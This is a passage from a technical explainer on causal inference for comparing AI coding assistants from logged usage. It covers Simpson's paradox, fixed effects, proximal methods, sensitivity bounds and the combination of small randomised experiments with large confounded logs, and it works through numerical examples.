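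Unlike courts, coding teams can test an option the user rejected. They can apply a rejected patch to a copy of the repository and run the project's tests, including tests that developers added later. The results don't fully replace the 30-day outcome, because nobody used or maintained that version of the code, but they can show whether most of the rejected patches were broken or working.

The team can also compare the rejected patch with the fix that the developer eventually wrote. If the two are nearly the same, she may have used the suggestion without accepting it, or she may have been about to write that code anyway. A better test is to hide some suggestions at random, as Penda did in shadow mode, and check how often developers write matching code without seeing them. If matches are more common when developers see the suggestion, rejected outputs are influencing their work, and the exclusion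 restriction fails.

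## When hidden user traits affect both model choice and success

In the examples with C and D, the company assigned the assistants at random, so neither had better users. If users instead pick a model from a menu, one model can attract better users, which biases the comparison before anyone sees an output. Suppose 500 experts and 500 novices each bring one task, and the success rates for A and B are the same as before. Suppose also that 80% of experts choose A and 80% of novices choose B.

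| | Tasks given to A | Successes with A | Tasks given to B | Successes with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 400 | 320 (80%) | 100 | 90 (90%) |
| Novices | 100 | 40 (40%) | 400 | 200 (50%) |
| Everyone | 500 | 360 (72%) | 500 | 290 (58%) |

A leads by 14 points in the log (95% interval 8 to 20), although B is 10 points better for both experts and novices. Statisticians call this reversal *Simpson's paradox*.

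Experts make up 80% of model A's users and 20% of model B's, a difference of 60 points, and their success rate is 40 points higher than novices' with either model. This biases the comparison in A's favour by 0.6 × 40 = 24 points, so A appears 14 points better than B when it is actually 10 points worse.

If the log records expertise, stratifying by it recovers the true success rates of 60% for A and 70% for B. Inverse propensity scoring gives the same rates if it uses separate propensities for each expertise group: (320 ÷ 0.8 + 40 ÷ 0.2) ÷ 1,000 for A and (90 ÷ 0.2 + 200 ÷ 0.8) ÷ 1,000 for B. Each model handled half of all tasks, so using the overall choice rate of 0.5 would give every row a weight of 2 and produce 72% and 58% again.

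In real logs, model choice varies with the task, and success varies with how long the user has had an account. Anthropic (2026) found that paying Claude users chose Opus, then the company's most capable class of model, for 55% of computing and mathematical tasks and 45% of educational ones. People who had signed up at least six months earlier had a success rate about 5 percentage points higher than newer users. The difference was 3 points when comparing the same kind of task, and 4 points after further adjustment for the model, country and type of use. Claude judged whether each conversation succeeded, and the long-standing users were those who had chosen to stay.

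Time since sign-up could not reverse the ranking of A and B. If success rates differ by 5 points between experienced and newer users, even a 60-point difference in the models' shares of experienced users would shift the comparison by only 3 points. But time since sign-up is a crude measure of skill, and a company can adjust for it because it is logged. Expertise in the user's own codebase may matter more, and few logs record it.

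### Inferring expertise from text and history

Prompts contain clues about expertise. One developer pastes in the exact error and names the function she suspects, while another writes only that the dates are broken. If expertise wasn't recorded, an analyst can adjust for prompt embeddings and user history instead. This assumes that no hidden confounder remains after adjusting for the text and history.

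Adjusting for a rough guess at expertise can leave most of the bias in place. Suppose a classifier labels 80% of experts and 80% of novices correctly, whichever model they use. Adjusting for its labels gives estimated success rates of 69% for A and 61% for B, which removes only about a quarter of the bias. The labels would have to be about 92% accurate for B to come out ahead.

Richer text can create a different problem. If a prompt names the model or quotes its earlier replies, an embedding of that prompt can reveal which model the user chose. The estimated propensities then end up close to 0 or 1, so overlap appears to be missing even if similar users chose both models. *The Confounder Trap* (2026) describes this failure in studies of how wording affects readers, where the text used for adjustment includes the words that define the treatment. Masking those words before computing the representation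 reduced bias in its simulations. The equivalent for a log is to remove model names and any model-written text before computing the embedding.

Removing too much text can also discard the confounder. *Text Rationalization for Robust Causal Effect Estimation* (2025) tests a method that keeps only selected parts of each document. When the researchers spread the confounding over entire clinical notes, using the full text gave less bias, although the selected text still scored better on the overlap diagnostic. Expertise probably shows throughout a prompt, so an analyst shouldn't take better overlap as proof of less bias.

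It also matters whether the developer wrote the prompt before or after choosing the model. If she chose the model first, she may have written a longer prompt because she trusts that model with detail. The prompt is then partly a result of her choice, and adjusting for it can hide some of the model's effect or introduce a new bias. Adjusting for her past acceptance rate can cause the same problems if that rate depends on which models she used.

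### Comparing each user with herself

Some users try both models on many tasks. In the example, comparing a user's own results would show B ahead by ten points whether she was an expert or a novice. A regression can make this comparison by giving each user her own baseline, called a *fixed effect*. *Causal inference for data centric engineering* (2022) recommends fixed-effects regressions over comparisons between people when the data allow, because they adjust for any unrecorded trait that stays constant. A *random-effects* regression also gives each user a baseline but assumes that it is unrelated to which model she picks, which is false here.

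User fixed effects don't correct for differences between one user's tasks. Developers may try A first and save B for bugs that A couldn't fix. If B is 10 points better on the same task, but its tasks are 15 points less likely to succeed because they are harder, the within-user comparison will show A ahead by 5 points. A user's skill also changes, so someone who moves from A to B over several months will do better with B partly because she has had more practice.

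*Learning Causality for Longitudinal Data* (2025) describes *interactive* fixed-effects models, which allow for hidden factors that vary over time as well as between people. These models might capture a user's gradual learning, but probably not a decision that depends on the bug she is currently working on.

People who always use the same model contribute nothing to a within-user comparison. *Fixed-Effects Models for Causal Inference in Longitudinal Cluster Randomized and Quasi-Experimental Trials* (2026) shows that in a related setting, where groups change treatment over time, the usual estimate generally applies to an *overlap population*, which gives more weight to cases where either treatment was likely. Suppose half of an assistant's users switch between models A and B and get no benefit from B, while the other half never switch and would gain 20 points from it. The average gain across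 all users is 10 points, but the within-user estimate is zero.

### Two imperfect signals of the same trait

*Proximal* methods use two imperfect signals of a hidden trait to remove bias that neither signal could remove alone. *An Introduction to Proximal Causal Learning* (2020) presents the general theory.

Suppose the log records whether each developer uses keyboard shortcuts and whether the last fix she wrote by hand before either model was available lasted 30 days. Each is true of 80% of experts and 20% of novices.

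| Model chosen | Uses shortcuts | Tasks | Earlier fix lasted | Success now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 340 | 76% | 78% |
| A | No | 160 | 50% | 60% |
| B | Yes | 160 | 50% | 70% |
| B | No | 340 | 24% | 52% |

In the two middle rows, half of the earlier fixes lasted, so both groups must contain the same share of experts. Comparing these groups gives the true values, 60% for A and 70% for B. Adjusting for shortcuts alone would have given 69% and 61%, the same as with the classifier.

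Rows rarely match this neatly. When they don't, the analyst fits a *bridge function*, which here is a line for each model that relates the share of earlier fixes that lasted to the current success rate. The model's value is the success rate on its line at 50%, the share for all users. A common shortcut is to predict the earlier outcome from the model and the first signal, then regress success on the model and that prediction.

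The shortcut signal is a *negative control exposure*, which may be related to model choice but does not directly affect success. The earlier fix is a *negative control outcome*, which reflects skill but which the choice of model cannot have affected. *Proximal Causal Inference with Text Data* (Chen, Bhattacharya and Keith, 2024) sets out the conditions these signals must meet. Among users with the same hidden trait and logged context, the two signals must be unrelated to each other, the negative control outcome must be unrelated to model choice, and the negative control exposure must be unrelated to success with a given model. Both signals must also carry enough information about the trait.

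Nobody can test the first three conditions directly without observing the trait, so the analyst has to argue for them from knowledge of the setting. *Semiparametric proximal causal inference* (2020) describes the task as correctly sorting measured variables into common causes and the two kinds of signal. For example, *A regression-based approach for bidirectional proximal causal inference* (2025) cites a study that dealt with hidden socioeconomic differences by using the generosity of welfare payments as the negative control exposure and the prison population as the negative control outcome. In the coding example, the method would fail if an employer's training taught people both to use shortcuts and to write better tests.

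Chen and colleagues extract both signals from text. In a simulation with a true effect of 1.3, using two separate texts gave estimates of 1.30 with one classifier and 1.34 with two. Using the same text for both signals gave 1.43 and 1.41, because its quirks affected both signals. They then used real hospital notes with simulated treatments and outcomes. There, a language model inferred a diagnosis from the notes, and adjusting directly for that diagnosis left a large bias. The proximal method had little bias in the two settings that passed a check on the signals.

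The check requires the odds ratio between the two signals to be above 1, so that they share some information, and below a limit the analyst chooses. Chen and colleagues used a limit of 2, which would reject the pair in the table because its odds ratio is about 4.5, even though the pair meets every condition. A sensible limit therefore depends on how accurate the signals are.

They also assume that the texts affect nothing except the inferred signals. A prompt breaks this assumption because it also affects the model's response. Old code-review comments and forum posts would be better sources because the assistant never receives them.

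### How far a hidden trait could move the answer

If none of these assumptions is believable, an analyst can still find the range of possible success rates by assuming a limit on how much a hidden trait influences model choice. Under the *marginal sensitivity model*, among users with the same logged context, knowing the trait would multiply or divide the odds of choosing a model by at most a factor Λ. *A Convex Framework for Confounding Robust Inference* (2023) traces this sensitivity model to work by Tan in 2006.

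Without the expertise column, every user appears to have a 50% chance of choosing A, or odds of 1. An expert's true chance is 80%, or odds of 4, and a novice's is 20%, or odds of 1/4. Both true odds differ from the apparent odds by a factor of 4, so the true Λ is 4.

The limit on the odds becomes a limit on the weights. If w is the inverse propensity weight based on the logged context, the correct weight for each row lies between

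1 + (w − 1) ÷ Λ and 1 + (w − 1) × Λ.

Here w is 2, so with Λ = 4 each of A's 500 tasks could represent between 1.25 and 5 tasks. Their average weight must still be 2, because together they represent 1,000 tasks. In the extreme case that satisfies both conditions, 100 tasks have a weight of 5 and the other 400 have a weight of 1.25.

To find A's lowest possible success rate, give the 100 heavy weights to failures. The 360 successes then represent 360 × 1.25 = 450 tasks, or 45%. For the highest, give the heavy weights to successes. The 140 failures then represent 175 tasks, leaving a success rate of 82.5%. The same calculation for other values of Λ gives these ranges:

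| Λ | True chance of choosing A | Success rate of A | Success rate of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 72% | 58% |
| 1.5 | 40% to 60% | 65% to 77% | 48% to 65% |
| 2 | 33% to 67% | 58% to 79% | 43.5% to 68.5% |
| 4 | 20% to 80% | 45% to 82.5% | 36% to 74% |
| No limit | 0% to 100% | 36% to 86% | 29% to 79% |

The ranges meet at 65% when Λ is 1.5, and at that value or higher we can't tell from the log which model is better. When Λ is 4, its true value, the ranges contain the true rates of 60% and 70%, but B could be anywhere from 46 points worse than A to 29 points better. These figures leave out sampling error, which would widen the ranges.

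The condition on the average weight narrows the bounds considerably. An earlier method by Zhao, Small and Bhattacharya self-normalises the weights but doesn't fix their average. With that method, A would fall between 39% and 91% at Λ = 4, and the ranking would be undetermined from about Λ = 1.36. Dorn and Guo (2021) warn in *Sharp Sensitivity Analysis for Inverse Propensity Weighting via Quantile Balancing* that bounds this loose can make a finding look more fragile than it is.

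With logged context, the weights must have the right average in every context, not just overall. If users chose A for half of all long prompts, the probabilities of choosing A must still average one half across those prompts after accounting for any hidden trait. Dorn and Guo show that one condition, based on a quantile of the outcome in each context, captures all these restrictions and gives the narrowest possible, or *sharp*, bounds. The gain is largest when the logged context predicts the outcome well. Their guarantees for estimating the bounds assume a continuous outcome, so they don't directly cover a binary one, such as whether a fix worked.

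### Choosing a policy for the worst case

Bounds can also help decide which model each user should get. In *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement*, Kallus and Zhou (2018) compare each candidate policy with a baseline, such as current practice, using the weights within the limits that make the candidate look worst. They then choose the policy with the best worst-case result. Keeping the baseline always gives a difference of zero, so the chosen policy should do no worse than the baseline, apart from sampling error, if Λ is large enough.

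To see why that proviso matters, suppose B is the default model and the team sets Λ to 1.2. A's lowest possible success rate is then 69% and B's highest is 61.5%, so the method would switch everyone to A, and the success rate would fall by ten points. With Λ = 4, the method would keep the default, whether that was B or A.

Kallus and Zhou tested the method on hormone therapy after menopause. An observational study had suggested that the therapy reduced heart disease by 40% to 50%, but a randomised trial had to stop treatment early because heart disease increased. One likely reason for the difference is that women who chose the therapy had healthier habits. Kallus and Zhou learned policies from 48,458 observational records and evaluated them on 13,594 women in the trial. The outcome was blood pressure, adjusted by an artificial bonus for treatment that they varied to represent its other benefits.

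With a small bonus, the robust method avoided harm by treating almost nobody. With a moderate bonus, policies from standard methods did worse than treating nobody, while the robust policy did better for some values of Λ. With a large bonus, the robust method was too conservative, and ordinary inverse propensity scoring did better. The experiment shows the method working on real confounding, but whether it improved on the baseline depended on a bonus the researchers made up.

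Later work computes the worst case with a formula instead of searching over weights. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) derives formulas for a policy's worst-case value and its worst-case improvement over a baseline. *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (Hess, Frauen and colleagues, 2025) estimates sharp bounds on a policy's value and chooses the policy with the best bound.

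Hess and colleagues compared the methods in simulations, giving the true Λ to both their own robust method and Kallus and Zhou's. At Λ = 2, ordinary inverse propensity scoring improved most on a random policy, by 1.31 units compared with 1.12 for their method. At Λ = 10, their method improved on the random policy by 0.64, Kallus and Zhou's by 0.16 and inverse propensity scoring by 0.06. They explain that Kallus and Zhou's method quickly returns to its baseline as Λ grows.

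Avoiding the baseline is not always an advantage. With Λ = 4 in the running example, A's worst case is 45% and B's is 36%, so a team that maximised the worst-case value would choose A, the worse model. Sharper bounds make better use of the log, but they can't determine which of the possible explanations for the data is true.

### Arguing for a value of Λ

No amount of data from the log can determine Λ. A common approach, described by Hess and colleagues, is to report the smallest value of Λ that would overturn the conclusion. Here that value is 1.5, so a hidden trait could overturn the conclusion if it moved the chance of choosing A from 50% to 60% for some users and to 40% for others. This calculation doesn't establish whether such a trait is plausible.

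Kallus and Zhou used recorded traits to gauge how much a hidden trait might matter. They left out one recorded variable at a time and measured how much the odds of treatment changed. Apart from strong predictors such as age, most variables changed the odds by a factor between 0.8 and 1.2. If no hidden trait mattered more than these, a policy that was safe up to about that level would be enough. They then plotted how each policy would perform if the true Λ were larger or smaller than the one used in training, and found that training with 1.14 protected against values up to 1.2 with little loss in performance.

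The benchmark may need to be higher for assistants. Anthropic found that Claude users chose Opus for 34% of tasks associated with software developers and 12% of those associated with tutors, an odds ratio of 3.8. If the average user's odds were midway between the two, Λ would be about 2. A hidden trait that strong would be enough to explain A's apparent lead.

A hidden trait may also be stronger than every recorded one, since companies record what is easy to record. *The Language of Approval* (2025), a study of which features of online posts attract positive feedback, added simulated confounders to its model until the estimated effects were no longer significant. For most of the effects tested, a confounder would have needed to explain more than 13% of the remaining variation in both the feature and the feedback, while the strongest recorded confounder explained 12%. That margin is narrow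 if the most important trait was not recorded.

Choosing Λ by testing which value produces the best policy would be a mistake. Hess and colleagues created confounding in data from a stroke trial by removing 60% of certain patients depending on their blood pressure, then deleting the blood pressure column. That should have shifted the odds of treatment by a factor of roughly two, but their method performed best with its parameter set to 24.

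The team can also limit the trait's effect on success. The bounds at Λ = 4 allow all 100 heavily weighted tasks to fail, as if the trait predicted failure perfectly, but novices using A fail only 60% of the time. Suppose the team is confident that the share of experts differs by at most 60 points between the models' users, and that experts succeed at most 40 points more often than novices. The bias is then at most 24 points, and B is between 38 points worse and 10 points better than A. This range is narrower than the one from Λ alone, but it needs a second assumption that the team can't check from the log, and the true difference is at the edge of the range.

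### When the bounds decide nothing

A manager could reasonably object that a range from 46 points worse to 29 points better doesn't help choose a model. With no limit on Λ, the bounds on the difference between two models always span 100 points and include a tie. More rows from the same log won't narrow those bounds, but an analyst who wants a clear answer can always get one by assuming a smaller Λ.

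But the alternative in this example was an interval that put the wrong model 8 to 20 points ahead. Bounds can also show which model is better when the difference is larger. If the log had shown success rates of 90% for A and 30% for B, A's lowest possible rate at Λ = 4 would be 75% and B's highest would be 56%, so A would be better even with confounding that strong. A 14-point lead is too small for that, and a team that needs to know which model is better would learn more by assigning the model at random for some requests.

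## Combining a large log with a small randomised experiment

If a coin flip decides which model handles each request, experts and novices are equally likely to get A and B, and the plain averages estimate the true success rates of 60% and 70%. A team can do this for a small share of traffic, called a *randomised slice*, and leave the menu in place for everyone else. The slice gives a fair comparison but a small one, so the team has to decide how far to rely on the larger, unfair comparison from the rest of the traffic.

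### How large the slice has to be

Let a and b be the two success rates. To have an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5% significance level, a team needs about

requests per model = 7.85 × [a(1 − a) + b(1 − b)] ÷ (b − a)².

For A and B this is 7.85 × (0.24 + 0.21) ÷ 0.01, or 353 requests per model and 706 in all. On a product with 20,000 requests a week, collecting them from a 1% slice takes about 25 days, and the last outcome arrives 30 days after that. With a 5% slice, collection takes about five days, and the wait for the last outcome is the same. Both figures assume that every request comes from a different developer and that the team can find every outcome.

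The slice sends 353 requests to A that B would have handled better, which means about 35 fewer working fixes. Giving everyone A by mistake would lose 2,000 fixes a week. The slice loses no fixes compared with the menu in this example, because users' own choices also succeed 65% of the time. It would lose more where users choose well, and people dislike having a choice taken away, which is why Jin and Syrgkanis expect such experiments to stay small.

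A randomised slice needs fewer requests if the analysis predicts outcomes from data logged before random assignment. Adjusting for expertise, for example, would cut the requirement from 353 requests per model to about 290. *Can Language Models Boost the Power of Randomized Experiments Without Statistical Bias?* (2025) uses a language model to make such predictions from each participant's background data, including free text. It warns that simply inserting these predictions into the estimate can introduce bias.

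Estimating the difference between models separately for each group of users takes more randomised requests. To detect model B's lead among novices alone, the team needs 385 novices per model, or about 1,540 requests if half of all users are novices. *Budgeted Active Experimentation for Treatment Effect Estimation from Observational and Randomized Data* (2026) proves that with d kinds of user and n randomised requests, the error in general shrinks no faster than √(d/n), even with an unlimited log. Ten kinds of user therefore need about ten times as many randomised requests as one kind to reach the same error.

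### Averaging the two sources

With 353 requests per model, the slice estimates the gap with a standard error of about 3.6 points. A very large log has almost no sampling error, but it has a bias. The simplest combination is a weighted average:

estimate = (1 − λ) × slice estimate + λ × log estimate.

If the log's bias were known to be 2 points, the best λ would be 3.6² ÷ (3.6² + 2²), or about 0.76, and the typical error would fall from 3.6 points to 1.7. With the 24-point bias from the menu, the best λ is about 0.02, so the log barely improves the estimate.

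The bias is unknown, so Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025) choose λ by cross-validation in *Cross-Validated Causal Inference*. They split the experiment into, say, five parts and hold one out. For each candidate λ, they combine the other four parts with the whole log and measure how far the result falls from the held-out part. They repeat this for each part and keep the λ with the smallest average squared distance. A badly biased log consistently pulls the combined result away from the held-out results, so it gets a weight near zero.

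In their simulations, this lowered the mean squared error by 10% to 35% compared with the experiment alone when the log's bias was about 0.8 of the experiment's standard error. The method broke even at about 1.2 standard errors, and at about 2 standard errors its mean squared error was 1.2 to 1.8 times that of the experiment alone. For the slice of 706 requests, these three levels of bias are roughly 3, 4 and 7 percentage points. The slice can't reliably detect a 7-point bias, even though a bias of that size makes the method less accurate than the experiment alone.

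Yang and colleagues also used an American job-training trial with 185 trainees and 260 controls. The estimated gain in yearly earnings was $1,794 from the trial alone. Comparing the trainees with people from a national survey instead gave an estimated loss of $15,205, and cross-validation rightly gave the survey no weight. After adjustment for age, schooling, past earnings and other traits, the estimated gains were $1,671 using the trial and $4 using the survey. Cross-validation then gave the survey an average weight of about 0.8, and the combined estimate was $1,282.

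In simulated data resembling the trial and two surveys, where the researchers knew the true effect, the combined estimate beat the trial alone in only one of six configurations. This is worse than the abstract suggests, which reports that the method is reliable.

A better rule for choosing λ can't remove the problem. Yang and colleagues prove that if a method stays accurate whatever the log's bias, its error shrinks only in proportion to 1/N, where N is the size of the experiment, even when the bias is zero. *Minimax Rates and Adaptivity in Combining Experimental and Observational Data* (2021) studies the same limit. *Shrinkage through multiple identifiability* (2026) summarises the result by saying that a team should pool the log with the experiment if it knows that the bias is smaller than the experiment's noise, and otherwise use the experiment alone. Without that knowledge, a confidence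 interval that is always valid can be shorter than the experiment's own by at most a constant factor.

### Correcting the log instead

Averaging the log's estimate with the experiment's dilutes the log's bias. *Removing Hidden Confounding by Experimental Grounding* (Kallus, Puli and Shalit, 2018) instead estimates the bias and subtracts it. This is useful when the experiment covers only some of the users the team cares about.

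The method first uses the log to estimate B's apparent advantage over A, ω(x), for each kind of request x. Each request in the experiment gives a very noisy but unbiased estimate of B's true advantage. If a fair coin assigns each request to A or B, the estimate is twice the outcome when B handled the request and minus twice the outcome when A did. The analyst subtracts ω(x) from each of these estimates and regresses the result on the request's features to get a correction, η(x). The final estimate of B's advantage is ω(x) + η(x).

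Suppose the team can randomise only Python tasks. In the log, B is 14 points behind on Python and 4 points behind on Java, but in the experiment, it is 10 points ahead on Python. The correction is 24 points, so the method estimates that B is 20 points ahead on Java. This estimate is right if experts prefer A equally strongly in both languages. But if company policy decides which model Java developers use, the log was already right about Java, and the correction adds a 24-point error.

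Kallus and colleagues assume that the correction is a simple function, such as a straight line, which the analyst can estimate from the experiment and extend to other requests. B's advantage itself can be arbitrarily complicated. They point out that this is a weaker assumption than having no hidden confounder, which would make the correction zero everywhere. But Fawkes, O'Riordan and colleagues (2025), in *The Hardness of Validating Observational Studies with Experimental Data*, prove that an experiment can expose bias in observational estimates but can't remove it without an assumption about how smoothly the correction varies.

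Kallus and colleagues tested the method on 4,218 pupils from a Tennessee trial that randomly assigned children to small or regular classes. They used between 10% and 50% of the rural and inner-city pupils as the experiment. To create a confounded log, they took most of the others but dropped the better-scoring half of those in small classes. The corrected estimates predicted the effects for held-out pupils more accurately than estimates from either source alone. However, the researchers created the confounding with one simple rule, so it was probably easier to correct than the confounding in a real log.

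Grounding gains little for Python tasks alone. If the correction is a constant, the corrected average for those tasks equals the experiment's estimate and has the same standard error.

### Replaying the models

Unlike a job-training programme, a language model can also be rerun on past cases. Jin and Syrgkanis use this replay to see what each model would have written for a given request. They use the randomised experiment to learn an unbiased rule for scoring those outputs, and only then use the log to make the rule less noisy.

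Let M be an output, and let r*(x, m) be the average outcome in the experiment when the context was x and the output was m. Their theorem is that the value of model a in context x is

q(x, a) = E[r*(x, M)], with M drawn by replaying model a on x.

Averaging q over contexts gives the model's overall value. Suppose a patch's chance of success depends only on whether it includes a test. In the experiment, patches with a test succeed 75% of the time and those without one 55%. In replay, A adds a test to 25% of its patches and B to 75%. A's value is then 0.25 × 75% + 0.75 × 55% = 60%, and B's is 0.75 × 75% + 0.25 × 55% = 70%.

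A scoring rule learned from the menu log would be different. Patches with tests come mostly from B, whose users are mostly novices, so they succeed only 69% of the time in the log, while patches without tests succeed 61% of the time. Scoring the replayed patches with these rates gives 63% for A and 67% for B. This gap is less than half its true size, but it correctly puts B ahead, whereas the raw success rates in the same log put A ahead by 14 points. Scoring by output pools the two models' users, which removes part of the bias. If the rule could distinguish the models by their style, it would reproduce the raw rates of 72% for A and 58% for B.

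The theorem needs the following conditions:

- Chance decides which model each user in the experiment gets.
- Replay produces what the model would really have produced, and the experiment contains outputs of the same kinds.
- The same context, output and user lead to the same outcomes in the experiment as they would after a full launch.
- The user's hidden traits don't affect the output, except through the logged context.
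- The model affects the outcome only through its output.
- The experiment's requests are typical of those the team cares about.

Memory across chats can violate the fourth condition. If an assistant remembers that a user is a novice and writes simpler patches for her, her expertise affects the output. Logging the remembered text as part of the context would solve this, but Jin and Syrgkanis limit the theorem to single exchanges because users steer longer ones. Replay also fails if an agent read a web page or repository that has since changed and nobody saved a copy.

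The fifth condition fails whenever users react to something other than the text. For example, B may be so slow that developers give up and fix the bug themselves, or its reputation may be so good that they skip the review. These effects don't appear in a replayed patch, but the plain averages in the randomised slice include them. A team should therefore compute those averages too, and treat a clear disagreement with the replay estimate as a warning.

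There is little reason to use replay with two models and 706 outcomes, because the slice already compares the models. Replay is more useful with 20 models and 20 outcomes. Each model then has about one outcome of its own, so the team can learn something only by using an outcome for one model's output to help score similar outputs from the others. The theorem doesn't cover a model that was absent from the experiment.

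### Six scoring rules on news summaries

Jin and Syrgkanis compared six ways of learning the scoring rule. Their first benchmark had 48 news articles and 20 summarising systems, with one stored summary for each pair of article and system. A language model scored every summary for faithfulness, coverage, clarity and conciseness. They invented four types of user who gave these scores different weights, and used a formula to set which system each type tended to choose.

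The researchers then used each scoring rule to recommend a system for held-out articles. They measured regret against the best system for each article, across 48 settings that varied the amount of data, the strength of self-selection and the definition of success.

| Scoring rule | How it uses the log | Average rank | Regret above the best rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-validated pooling | Fits the log and the experiment together | 2.04 | 4.8% |
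| Log only | Fits the log alone | 2.83 | 7.9% |
| Experiment only | Not at all | 2.90 | 8.8% |
| Grounded correction | Fits the log, then corrects it with the experiment | 3.21 | 7.9% |
| Pooled residual | Fits the log, then fits the remaining errors on both sources | 4.40 | 24.0% |
| Learned features | Only to find a short description of each output | 5.62 | 77.6% |

Pooling the log with the randomised data ranked first. The log alone ranked second, ahead of the randomised data alone, even though randomisation is supposed to make the comparison valid. The next table shows regret for one definition of success, in points on a 100-point scale.

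| Scoring rule | Log of 2,000, 20 randomised labels | Log of 2,000, 200 labels | Log of 20,000, 20 labels | Log of 20,000, 200 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-validated pooling | 1.28 | 1.28 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| Log only | 1.28 | 1.28 | 1.23 | 1.23 |
| Experiment only | 1.70 | 1.21 | 1.40 | 1.18 |
| Grounded correction | 2.00 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.35 |
| Learned features | 3.30 | 1.84 | 3.65 | 1.24 |

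The log clearly helped when there were 20 randomised labels, but with 200, the experiment alone did slightly better than any method that used the log. The results from pooling hardly changed between 20 and 200 labels, which suggests that cross-validation relied almost entirely on the log.

Most of these differences are too small to trust. The experiment-only rule does not use the log, so its two results with 20 labels should be the same, but they are 1.70 and 1.40. This chance difference of 0.3 points is larger than most of the differences between the better rules. Each run tested the recommendations on only about ten articles.

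There are also reasons to expect a log to do worse in real use. The user types all valued the same four qualities, so a summary that was good on all of them pleased everybody, whichever system its readers tended to pick. The benchmark also simulated users' choice of system with a formula, and a real developer who saves her hardest bugs for one model could bias the scores much more. The benchmark therefore shows that a confounded log can be good enough for recommending outputs, but not that a particular company's log is good enough.

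The log did less well at estimating how good each system is on average. With a log of 20,000 and between 100 and 800 randomised labels, its typical error was 4.8 points, more than twice the 2.0 points of the learned-features rule, which had been the worst at recommending. The experiment alone had a larger error than either, at 8.4 points. A doubly robust correction reduced the log's error to 3.9 points but nearly doubled the experiment's to 16.1, because with so few labels the correction was mostly noise.

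### Changing what counts as success in coding

The second benchmark used real software issues and stored patches from several coding agents. Tests showed whether each patch fixed the issue, and three other measures described its size, how localised it was and whether it stuck to the issue. Jin and Syrgkanis used a simulated log of 2,000 choices and 100 randomised labels, and varied how much of the reward depended on whether the patch fixed the issue.

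When fix success had no weight, the learned-features rule had the lowest regret, 0.4 points less than the best rule based on log outcomes. At a weight of 0.25 the two were practically tied, and at full weight the learned-features rule was 4.2 points worse. Its features described how a patch looked. They explained 35% of the variation in the reward at zero weight but only 8% at full weight, where the reward depended on whether the patch worked.

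A team that cares about the date function on day 30 is at the far end of that range, so it shouldn't compress patches into features chosen to predict what users like. Among the rules that used log outcomes, the log alone and cross-validated pooling performed too similarly to rank in most settings, and grounded correction was always worse than the better of the two. These rankings come from ten repetitions, and passing tests is only a stand-in for surviving 30 days.

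### Joining a short experiment to long records

Sometimes the randomised slice ends before its outcomes arrive, while the menu log goes back far enough to contain late outcomes for both models. *Combining Experimental and Observational Data to Estimate Treatment Effects* (Athey, Chetty and Imbens, 2020) shows how to connect the two datasets through an early signal recorded in both, such as whether the project's tests pass within a day.

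| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Tests pass, menu log | 77.5% | 60% |
| Fix works on day 30, menu log | 72% | 58% |
| Tests pass, randomised slice | 62.5% | 75% |
| Combined estimate for day 30 | 60% | 70% |

In the menu log, for both models, 90% of the fixes that pass last 30 days, as do 10% of those that don't pass. Applying these rates to the slice gives 0.625 × 90% + 0.375 × 10% = 60% for A and 0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 10% = 70% for B. Unlike the surrogate index, this method can use different rates for each model, so it allows for a model affecting the late outcome in ways that the early signal doesn't capture. But it requires late outcomes for every model it compares.

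Athey and colleagues' main assumption, *latent unconfoundedness*, is that among developers who would get the same early result with a given model, the choice of model is unrelated to how the fix would turn out later. This means that whatever makes A's users different must show up fully in the early result.

Their example is class size. In the Tennessee trial, small classes raised third-grade scores by 0.181. In New York's school records, pupils in small classes scored 0.087 lower in third grade and 0.183 lower in eighth grade, probably because schools put struggling children in small classes. The correction turned the estimated eighth-grade effect positive. In a later version, *The Experimental Selection Correction Estimator* (2025), corrected estimates from school records matched the trial's results for test scores, whereas adjusting for recorded traits made no difference. The paper estimates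 that cutting class sizes by 25% raises high-school graduation by 0.7 percentage points.

The class-size studies rely on the assumption that pupils in Tennessee are similar to pupils elsewhere with the same recorded traits. Running the experiment on a random sample of interactions from the same product as the log largely avoids this problem.

*Combining Experimental and Observational Data for Identification and Estimation* (2022) considers the alternative assumption that the bias is the same for early and late outcomes. The New York records understated the third-grade effect by 0.087 + 0.181 = 0.268. Adding that to their eighth-grade estimate of −0.183 gives an effect of 0.085. For A and B, the same calculation would put B 16 points ahead instead of 10, because self-selection shifts the pass rates by 30 points and the day-30 rates by only 24.

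Latent unconfoundedness fails if expertise still affects whether a fix lasts after it passes the tests. Suppose passing fixes last 95% of the time for experts, who maintain their code, and 80% of the time for novices. A's passing fixes in the log come mostly from experts and B's mostly from novices, so the method overrates A and underrates B. It would estimate B's lead at 4 points when the true lead is almost 10.

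*Long-term Causal Inference Under Persistent Confounding via Data Combination* (Imbens, Kallus and colleagues, 2022) handles this case with three early signals in sequence, such as test results on day 1, review comments on day 3 and edits on day 7. The first and third are imperfect signals of the hidden trait, like the keyboard shortcuts and earlier fixes in the proximal method. Among developers with the same trait, context and day-3 comments, the day-1 results must not help predict what happens on day 7 or day 30. In a test that added realistic confounding to data from a job-training experiment, the method's estimates had smaller errors than those from methods that ignored the trait's lasting effect.

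The early signal can also be too crude. A pass-or-fail result is a weak measure of a developer's skill, so developers with the same result may differ in ways that affect both their choice of model and their later success. *What Should an Experiment Measure?* (Kawato, 2026) shows that the experiment can make up for this by recording the same crude signal in the same way, plus a detailed measure of the trait that the log lacks. The analyst can then use the experiment to estimate how the two are related and work backwards from the crude signal in the log. The detailed measure can't have more levels than the crude one can separate, so a pass-or-fail signal supports only two levels of skill.

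This requires that, once skill is known, the crude signal carry no further information about model choice or the late outcome. That condition failed in Kawato's test on data from Job Corps, an American training programme. People in the same earnings category in year 3 went on to earn different amounts depending on how many weeks they had worked. Without the condition for later earnings, the data gave only a range for the programme's effect that included both gains and losses. The range became entirely positive only after Kawato also assumed that people in higher earnings categories don't, on average, earn less later.

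## Long conversations and returning users

A coding session usually has many turns, and each reply changes what the user types next. If the first patch for a date bug breaks something else, the developer's second message will be about the new error and may be more impatient. A policy's value therefore depends on the whole chain of replies. Those replies can also affect whether she comes back next month and what she asks for.

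### Weights that multiply

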